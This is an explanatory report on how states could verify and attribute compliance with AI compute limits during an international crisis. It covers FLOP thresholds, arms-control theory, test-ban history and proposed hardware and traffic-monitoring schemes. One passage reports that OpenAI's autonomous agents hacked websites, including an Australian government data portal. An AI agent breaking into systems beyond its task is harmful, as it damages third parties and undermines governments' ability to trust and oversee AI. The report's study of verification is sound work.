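# Verifying and Attributing Compliance with AI Compute Limits During an International Crisis

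## Compute limits, crises and the terms needed to discuss them

An AI compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the processing power, or compute, that developers may use to train or run artificial intelligence. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of this compute. Verifying a limit means judging whether a party is keeping to it. Attributing a violation means establishing which operator, and which state, is responsible. Both tasks are hard in peacetime and harder during an international crisis, when governments have days instead of months, expect each other to cheat, and may have to share evidence over a hotline or through a third country.

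As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement among states caps AI compute. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. President Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. American companies have made promises to the US government. Six of them accepted dates for hiring external auditors and setting up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but none of these milestones concerns the amount of compute. American export rules keep the most advanced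 chips from Chinese buyers, but the United States imposes them alone, so China has made no promise that anyone could verify.

The evidence on how a shared limit would work during a crisis is therefore indirect. It comes from theory, engineering proposals, laboratory tests, remote observation, investigations of incidents, and the record of hotlines, mediators and disputed ceasefires.

### Training, inference and the FLOP

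A modern AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, chips run examples through the model, measure how far off its output is and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. During inference, chips use the fixed parameters to compute answers to users' questions. Training a large model is usually one long job on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas inference consists of millions of short jobs that an operator can spread over many buildings.

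Training and inference can overlap. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explains that in this stage a model learns from a body of data and acquires its basic abilities. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Producing those attempts is inference, so a data centre running this stage does a good deal of both training and inference.

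The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers. Engineers can estimate the total from the model or from the hardware. For the common kind of language model the rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 tokens comes to roughly 10^26 FLOP.

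The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A quarter as many chips would need about 116 days. Because the hardware estimate depends on physical facts, an outsider has a better chance of checking it than the first estimate, which depends on the developer's own account of its model and data.

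A FLOP threshold is a point on this scale. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives a training run above an agreed threshold as one example of a violation, and puts the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025), the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so by about mid-2026 a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have restricted the largest runs but not routine ones. European law already sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for training. Developers may exceed it, but they take on extra duties if they do.

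### Limits on compute and limits on capability

A compute restriction limits chips, data centres or the size of training runs. A capability restriction limits what AI systems can do or what people may use them for, regardless of how much compute the systems need.

This difference was central to an argument about American law in late 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The fifth would deliberately slow the most powerful models. According to UA.News, he considered either capping the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable or forbidding them to train or deploy models above a certain capability level without adequate safety measures. Amodei prefers the capability limit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sees more promise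 in compute caps. He supports giving government the power to block a dangerous model, but he expects contested judgement calls whenever officials use it, given the state of the science of risk assessment.

OpenAI's rival proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, came out on the same day as Amodei's essay and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Rival states would have a worse version of this problem, since each would be reluctant to hand over its best model for a common test.

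Compute is easier to measure than capability. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, whereas chips are physical objects, large clusters are conspicuous, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes this narrow supply chain as a source of leverage for anyone trying to limit capabilities. On that view, limiting compute is a way to limit capabilities, which are the main concern.

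A state could comply fully with a compute limit while its AI continued to improve. FLOP measure the computation that goes into a model, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives two reasons why capability need not track it. Developers who trail a leader can adopt methods the leader has already proven and get more from the same compute. Each step up in capability also takes a multiple of the compute of the previous step, so a laboratory that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less ground than one might expect. If every step took ten times the compute, losing half its compute would set the laboratory back by about a third of a step. Developers can also improve results at inference by letting a finished model work longer on each question, and a limit on training runs does not restrict this.

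Washington and Beijing have so far come closer to restricting how AI is used than to limiting compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting chips would be little help, because software that recommends a strike and software that launches one could run on the same machines.

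### One cluster, several uses

AI chips and data centres are dual-use, meaning that they can do both permitted and prohibited work, or both civilian and military work. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, for example, most chips might answer questions from paying customers during the day, while some run small experiments that any likely agreement would allow. An intelligence agency might reserve a block for sorting intercepted messages, on terms that stop the operator from looking at the work. At night, when demand falls, scheduling software could assign the idle chips to a large training run, saving the parameters each morning and resuming each evening. With half the chips free for eight hours a night, at the speed assumed above, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 174 nights. This would require no new hardware or buildings, only a change in how jobs are allocated.

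Sometimes only the purpose of the work determines whether it is permitted. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale internal research continued. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable until 14 days after training it, but exempted safety and security research. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in which category. A similar exemption in an agreement between states would raise the same objection, with more at stake.

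### Monitoring, verification and attribution

Both of the following definitions of verification are incomplete. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Wasil and colleagues define it more narrowly as the ability to detect non-compliance, and they want detection to be reliable and to come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

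Suppose a satellite image shows that a data centre has given off much more heat since Tuesday. Collecting the image is monitoring. Analysts compare it with the operator's declaration that the site only serves customers, and with what they know about the site's chips and power supply, and conclude that a prohibited training run is probably under way. That judgement is verification. Investigators then trace the job through a leasing company to a developer in another country, and try to find out whether that country's government ordered it, tolerated it or didn't know about it. This is attribution, and it can fail even when the verification was sound.

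A declaration alone does little to show compliance. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that its pause happened, since no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one. The blog still believes that some delay did occur, because the company disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable for a listed company, but rival governments in a crisis face no comparable penalty for lying to each other. OpenAI has described the same uncertainty among companies, saying that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

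### Two kinds of crisis

One kind of crisis begins as a military confrontation that has little to do with AI. Two states mobilise over a border or an island, and a temporary limit on AI becomes one part of a de-escalation package, alongside troop withdrawals or a halt to flights. Each government knows who its adversary is and fears that the other side will use the pause to get ahead, so verification is the pressing problem.

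In the other kind of crisis, an AI incident causes the confrontation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The first task in such a crisis is attribution, which means establishing whose system was responsible and whether anyone ordered the intrusion. The best evidence is probably in a company's logs, which the company has reasons to keep private.

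The kind of crisis also affects what a compute limit can achieve. An agent breaking into a power company's network is an already trained model running inference, so halting large training runs would not stop it, although a halt might show restraint while investigators work. The two kinds of crisis can overlap. A stray agent that would cause minor diplomatic friction in a calm period could look like the start of a war during a naval standoff.

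### A hypothetical 30-day freeze

In this hypothetical case, States A and B are rivals, and State C hosts data centres where firms from both rent capacity. On the first day of a crisis, all three states agree to stop training runs above 10^26 FLOP for 30 days. Inference and existing military uses of AI continue.

The terms are simple enough to agree on quickly, but they leave a great deal open. A firm in B may have a run in progress that stands at 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the first day. If the freeze applies only to the running total, the firm can continue until it crosses the limit. A new run on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would not cross the limit until day 29, so under this rule it would not become a violation until the freeze had almost expired. The limit therefore has to apply to a run's planned size, which only the developer knows for certain. The firm could also stop at 9 × 10^25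 FLOP, call the result a finished model and start a "new" run from its parameters.

Anyone who has to check the freeze faces five questions:

- What is running? The same chips may be serving customers, which the freeze allows, or training a model above the limit, which it forbids. Reinforcement learning mixes the two. If A describes a busy cluster as an existing military use, B can hardly expect to look inside.
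- Where is it running? A and B each have data centres at home, some of which the other may not know about, and both have firms with capacity in C.
- For whom is it running? An operator in C knows which account pays the bill, but the account may belong to a reseller or a subsidiary. Renting abroad is a live issue already. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists it as a way around some forms of verification, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, as The Straits Times reported.
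- Who says so? The claim that a run has stopped, or has not, could come from the developer, the data centre's operator, a government, an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. All of them except perhaps the inspector have an interest in the answer, and C has customers on both sides.
- Who hears about it? If A suspects a violation by a B firm in C, it can tell B privately, ask C to look into it, or accuse B in public. A private message gives B room to stop the run quietly, and also room to deny that there ever was one. A public accusation is harder to ignore and harder for either side to retreat from. The parties may later disagree even about who carried the messages, as India and Pakistan have over their ceasefire of May 2025.

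## What theory says about checking limits between rivals

Most of the answers to those five questions are inside the inspected state, in its data centres and its companies' records and customer lists. Political scientists have long asked why governments refuse access to such information even when an agreement would leave them better off. Their theories come from the study of warships, missiles and nuclear tests, so applying them to AI chips takes some extrapolation.

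### The transparency-security trade-off

Two rivals who both limited their arms could keep the same balance of power for less money, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could allow its rival to inspect.

One explanation for why rivals fail to agree on limits is that monitoring can reveal too much. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but that much monitoring may also expose weaknesses, such as the layout of a base or a shortage of ammunition, which the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race. Sometimes every level of access is either too low to reassure the monitoring state or too high to be safe for the monitored one. The two then make no agreement, although both would have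 preferred one.

Coe and Vaynman express this in a model in which State A monitors and State B may arm. In each round B can secretly invest in weapons at a cost k, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, B can try again, but A notices the attempt with probability τ. B has no reason to cheat as long as

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

where S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The right-hand side is B's expected profit from cheating. The left-hand side is what B expects to lose, since A can offer up to S as a reward for compliance and withdraw it if the weapons appear or if A catches the attempt.

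Suppose S is 20, G is 60, k is 1 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If B has a 10% chance of success per round, A must catch attempts about 17% of the time. If B's chance doubles to 20%, A must catch about 44%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rival that can arm quickly needs much closer watching.

Inspections can raise τ, but the more B reveals, the better A would do in a conflict. Beyond some point, A would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the bargain. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the access needed to deter B is less than the access that would tempt A. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some agreement would always be possible in the model, however quickly B could arm.

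Iraq is an extreme case of the trade-off. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. That office concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

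The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a more hopeful case. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

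Some analysts doubt that monitoring is the main obstacle. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, published by a hawkish American think tank, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the status quo that the United States wants to preserve, which makes meaningful arms control impossible. Coe and Vaynman would answer that enemies also save money by not racing, and that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The cases they study support them, but their theory assumes that both states would gain from a deal. A government that expects to win a race outright, or wants the confrontation, may not gain from one.

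### Where an AI cluster falls

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, based on a technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Monitors need more access to detect violations when distinguishability is low, and the same access reveals more information unrelated to compliance when integration is high.

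Vaynman and Volpe applied these scales to 24 armament technologies and found a different pattern for each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: the superpowers agreed limits and checked them largely by satellite | Large warships between the world wars: treaties worked without inspections, because spies could see the ships |
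| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections, which revealed little about their other forces | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing verification system. A technology can move into the dead zone. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

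Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail for the same reasons. They did not assess data centres, so where an AI cluster falls on their scales is a matter of judgement. Their data also leave out components such as microprocessors, partly because states have had little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of past agreements on chips does not show that such agreements would fail.

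A large cluster is fairly easy to distinguish from other buildings because it is big, runs hot and uses a lot of power, but its work is much harder to identify. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could switch to a prohibited training run overnight, and few weapons in Vaynman and Volpe's data convert that quickly. Integration is also high, because one site may hold commercial secrets, research and intelligence work.

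Where an agreement falls therefore depends on what it limits. A ceiling on the number of large data centres would resemble the naval treaties. A ceiling on training runs inside existing data centres, like the 30-day freeze, falls into the dead zone unless monitors can tell training from inference without seeing much else. Governments could reduce the risk of exposing military work by moving it into separate buildings exempt from inspection, but those buildings would then be the obvious place to hide a training run. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases.

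Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for such technologies states should limit behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, an agreement might forbid AI-directed attacks on power grids without restricting chips. The weakness of such an agreement is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage has occurred.

### How much verification is enough

Even if engineers knew exactly how often a monitoring system would miss a violation, governments would still have to decide whether that was good enough. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, treats this as a political problem in its own right, in which participants use arguments about verification to get the security outcome they already want. *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), likewise calls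 "adequacy" an essentially political or subjective concept.

The dispute over a nuclear test ban is the standard example. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and seven by February 1963. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* records that at one point in between, official policy was ten, while William Foster, head of the US disarmament agency, considered six acceptable. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, none in late 1961, and two or three in the winter of 1962–63.

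The two sides also misunderstood each other. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean, speaking without an interpreter present, had offered two to four inspections, but Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten.

Better seismology may partly explain why the United States lowered its demand, but the earthquakes had not changed. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, regards both figures, three and seven, as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

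A government can also demand strict verification because it does not want the agreement. According to SIPRI, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, though his chief negotiator thought Moscow was unlikely to accept that condition. *The politics of verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) finds that opponents of a test ban misrepresented uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw.

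Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements this way only because adequate monitoring really is dangerous. Gallagher reports a fact that counts against that view: the Reagan administration announced that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily. Both explanations are probably partly right, and a negotiator who hears that a compute limit is unverifiable has to work out which one applies.

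### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that in AI these problems make one another worse. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set size and submit it to monitoring. The agreement would give warning of large runs without capping them, and Daley assumes both governments want it. He concedes that a state expecting a small lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join.

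In his account, the inspected state fears what monitors might learn, so it restricts the data it provides. With less data, the monitoring state is less sure of compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement in the monitoring state cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive access, which increases the inspected state's fear of espionage.

Better technology can speed up the cycle. Software that finds a prohibited run in records of power and chip use may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. The inspected state also has to allow for future software that might extract more from records the monitor has kept.

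Daley proposes a design requirement called filterability. A monitoring channel should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the channel collected, retained and disclosed. Designers would test how much information leaks when a monitor repeats the same question or combines the answers with other data. Daley also wants a panel that both sides trust to test supposed methods of cheating against assumptions agreed beforehand. This would make it harder for opponents to raise a new engineering objection whenever agreement is near.

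The missile-factory sensor of 1987 was a filter in this sense, and it shows that better monitoring can ease the fear of espionage. But it only had to check one thing about a physical object leaving a building. Daley reports that recent work on minimising disclosure covers six narrow verification tasks, and he calls it conjecture whether filterability would hold against a hostile state. Filtering also does nothing to limit what satellites and spies reveal. The loop itself is untested. Daley argues for it from history and theory, without data on how strongly one step drives the next.

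### What a crisis changes

A crisis makes both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions harder to meet. When war may be days away, the location of a data centre's power supply is worth more to an attacker, so B will accept less access than in peacetime. A needs more access, because a violation might now affect the outcome of a war. B may also expel inspectors purely to protect itself, and A could easily mistake this for preparation to cheat, as American officials misread Iraq. Engineers also cannot design and test a filter in the first week of a confrontation, so the parties would depend on whatever they had built beforehand.

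However, the closer war seems, the more both sides save by avoiding it, which raises S in the model and allows an agreement to survive with weaker monitoring. States have kept to a pause under poor verification before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1958 while still arguing about inspections. The pause lasted nearly three years, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, and it survived American suspicions of secret Soviet tests until Moscow openly resumed testing in 1961. A 30-day freeze would be far shorter, but a training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion in the open air.

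False alarms also do more harm in a crisis. Coe and Vaynman leave them out of their model, but note that a higher rate of false alarms makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. Suppose monitors check 200 data centres every day during a 30-day freeze, and each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly indicating a prohibited run. They would make 6,000 checks and raise about six false alarms. In a calm period, each would lead to an awkward request for an explanation, but during a mobilisation, any of them could reach a government that is deciding whether to put its forces on alert. Monitors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more real violations or find them later.

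### How quickly monitors would have to act

The number of chips in a prohibited run determines how much time monitors have. The figures below use the earlier assumption of 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip and the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. Governments are assumed to need ten days after an alarm to confirm it, raise it with the other side and get the run stopped.

| Chips | Share of 10^26 FLOP reached in 30 days | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Latest useful alarm |
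|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 289 | Ceiling not reached during the freeze |
| 50,000 | 52% | 58 | Ceiling not reached during the freeze |
| 100,000 | 104% | 29 | About 19 days in |
| 200,000 | 207% | 14 | About 4 days in |
| 300,000 | 311% | 10 | None |

If the run uses 100,000 chips, monitors who check once a day have about 19 chances to catch it in time. For a 90% likelihood of catching it, each check needs to succeed about 11% of the time. If the run uses 200,000 chips, they have about four chances, and each check needs to succeed about 44% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume the checks are independent, and in practice a sensor that misses a site on Monday will probably miss it again on Tuesday.

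Coe and Vaynman point out that small violations need less monitoring when they barely shift the balance of power. The British Admiralty took this view of small breaches of naval tonnage limits. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips seems similarly minor, so monitors might reasonably concentrate on clusters ten times as large.

Unfinished runs are an exception. If a firm had taken a model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP before the freeze, it could copy the parameters to the hidden cluster and complete the remaining 10^25 in about 29 days. So the parties would need a record of every large unfinished run on the first day, as well as a way to find chips.

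Daley writes that a system that detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." He wants monitoring during training, perhaps through hardware that attests to its own use, and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. He also wants the parties to agree in advance on graduated penalties, such as extra inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. In a 30-day freeze, arguing about the penalty would use up part of the ten days in the table.

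### The weakness of training compute as a measure

All of this matters only to the extent that training compute predicts what the finished AI can do. Daley, too, warns that better algorithms and longer reasoning at inference weaken that connection.

Better algorithms could make the small hidden cluster more dangerous than the earlier figure suggests. If new methods needed only a tenth of the compute, 30 days would be enough for 10,000 chips to train a model that would have required the full 10^26 FLOP when negotiators set the ceiling. Algorithms are unlikely to improve that much within a month, so the main danger for a short freeze is that hurried negotiators adopt a threshold that is already years old.

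Inference is a more immediate difficulty, because a cluster of 10,000 chips, too small to break the training limit, could still support a large cyber operation with a model that already exists. For a model with 10^12 parameters, producing a token takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, so at the assumed speed the cluster could produce two million tokens per second. Chips usually do inference less efficiently than training, but even at a tenth of that rate, the cluster could run 4,000 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens per second.

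Daley still defends monitoring training compute for now, because a large run is easy to notice and can leave evidence before the model is complete. He regards training compute as a warning sign, which negotiators will have to redefine as the technology changes. He does not estimate how soon, so they cannot use his argument to set a date for revising a threshold.

### What role-play can show

Neither formal models nor the Cold War record shows how officials would handle an ambiguous alarm about a data centre if they had only days to respond. Crisis simulations, in which people play governments and react to scripted events, can explore part of this question. Organisers could give many teams the same evidence of a suspected training run, randomly assign them different deadlines, and count how often they accuse the other side, wait or ask for access. A consistent difference would suggest that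 the deadline affected the players' decisions.

A crisis game would not show how often real leaders would act as its players did. Players know that no war will follow, and they see only the evidence that the scriptwriters thought to include. A single game with one team per country is too little data for any estimate, but it may expose practical problems, such as two teams interpreting "training run" differently or not knowing whom to call.

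Daley proposes technical exercises, which could start unofficially or within each country. Laboratories, chip makers, government agencies and independent scientists would test what candidate monitoring systems detect, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It developed and tested ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles that participants can revise as they go.

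## Proposed verification schemes and how quickly they could start

Daley's exercises would need candidate verification systems to test, and researchers have published several engineering proposals for them since 2024. Some of the components are already on sale, but no rival states are known to have run a complete scheme together.

### The main designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, draws on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews. It divides verification into four tasks: checking that each declared job ran as the operator described; that its model, data and code meet the rules; that known data centres did no undeclared work; and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper proposes six layers of verification for these tasks.

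| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected logs of what they have run | Parties may not trust the chip's suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and monitors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and the need for a separate trusted cluster |
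| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | More hostile, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer could verify compliance alone if fully built, so several together would make up for each other's failures. This works only if the layers fail independently, but a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress.

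In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that an agreement may have to cover secret military uses. They describe two ways for an operator to prove what its chips did without exposing the work. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that hides data from outsiders while the chip processes it. The other adds purpose-built recording devices to the network. Both depend on a data centre that the parties build and guard jointly.

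*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how inspectors could locate chips, confirm that known chips are not training a large model, and check that the model being tested is the real one. It emphasises that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

The most restrictive design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the ceiling in the hypothetical 30-day freeze, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. States would move their AI chips into monitored facilities, and no cluster outside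 them could exceed the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22, so an exempt cluster could still carry out a run that requires approval. Scher and colleagues present the draft as an end goal and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

The four designs have much in common, partly because some of the same people worked on them. Aaron Scher is an author of three, and Miles Brundage of two. The similarities are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if four separate teams had produced the designs.

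### Counting chips and declaring work

The check described below combines these proposals. In it, State A monitors a 100,000-chip cluster in State B during the 30-day freeze on training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors first count the chips. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the inspectors visit the site and install security cameras to show that no declared chips leave. A learns from the count how much computing the site could do, but not what the site is doing. The inspectors also see the building's layout and power supply.

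Chips could reveal less by proving their location remotely. Servers in known places send a chip a coded question, and the delay before it answers limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer in its place from somewhere else.

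The operator then declares its jobs. The next stage, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is meant to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The cluster has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a new run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 69 million. Inspectors could therefore rule out a new run done entirely on this cluster if they could confirm that just 5% of the chip-hours went to other work. But an unfinished run already at 9 × 10^25 FLOP needs only about 7 million more, so to rule out its completion they would have to account for over 90% of the chip-hours. They would have to account for the same share to rule out a new run spread evenly over ten such clusters.

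An operator could also hide computing time by overstating how much a declared job needs. If it declares 10 million chip-hours for a job that takes 8 million, it can use the other 2 million for something else. Baker and colleagues say that estimating a job's best possible speed is an open problem.

The operator can declare each job without disclosing the work itself by giving State A a hash, a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, so State A learns nothing about the model, but the operator can't substitute a different one later.

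### Recording the traffic

A hash shows that the operator hasn't changed its account, but not that the account was true or complete. To check that, A needs a record of what the cluster sent and received. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" for this purpose.

The device has been designed but not built. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Its designers point out that suppliers already sell the main components and that other engineers have built traffic-cleaning equipment that works at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

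The device would sit inside the data centre, after the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. All traffic between the chips and the outside world would pass through it. A component called a warden would first remove places where the operator could hide a signal. Every packet of internet traffic carries technical details, such as port numbers, whose exact values hardly matter, so an operator could encode a message in them. The warden would overwrite them with random values. Either side could send signals if it chose those values itself, so each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two. The warden would also release packets on a fixed schedule, because the operator could also encode a message in the gaps between them.

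Another processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to A. Neither state has to trust the other's processor, because optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment transmits. B can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and A can confirm that B has not altered them.

Hashes can still leak information if each covers too little text. If a hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, A could calculate every possible hash in advance and look up which token it matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could crack any meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so they suggest sending at least ten together. The operator also has to store the original messages. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would need at most about 1,260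 petabytes of storage a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The biggest gap for a training freeze is that the device records only what crosses the data centre's boundary, so B could complete a prohibited run inside the cluster. The recording should make it hard to take the finished model out unnoticed, but B could use the model inside the building or wait until the freeze ended. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the device, so someone else has to guard against hidden transmitters.

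Baker and colleagues' second layer uses taps between the chips. These could detect the training run itself, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. However, Baker and colleagues say it is still an unsolved problem to confirm from this traffic that a cluster ran only its declared work.

### Rerunning a sample

State A now holds a long list of hashes and can challenge any of them. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and the one A picks covers a whole answer of 120 packets and the first 30 packets of the next. The operator looks up the questions that produced those answers and sends them, along with the model, to a separate trusted facility. Computers there rerun the model on the questions, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the new hash matches the one A holds, A can be confident that the cluster did this piece of work as declared.

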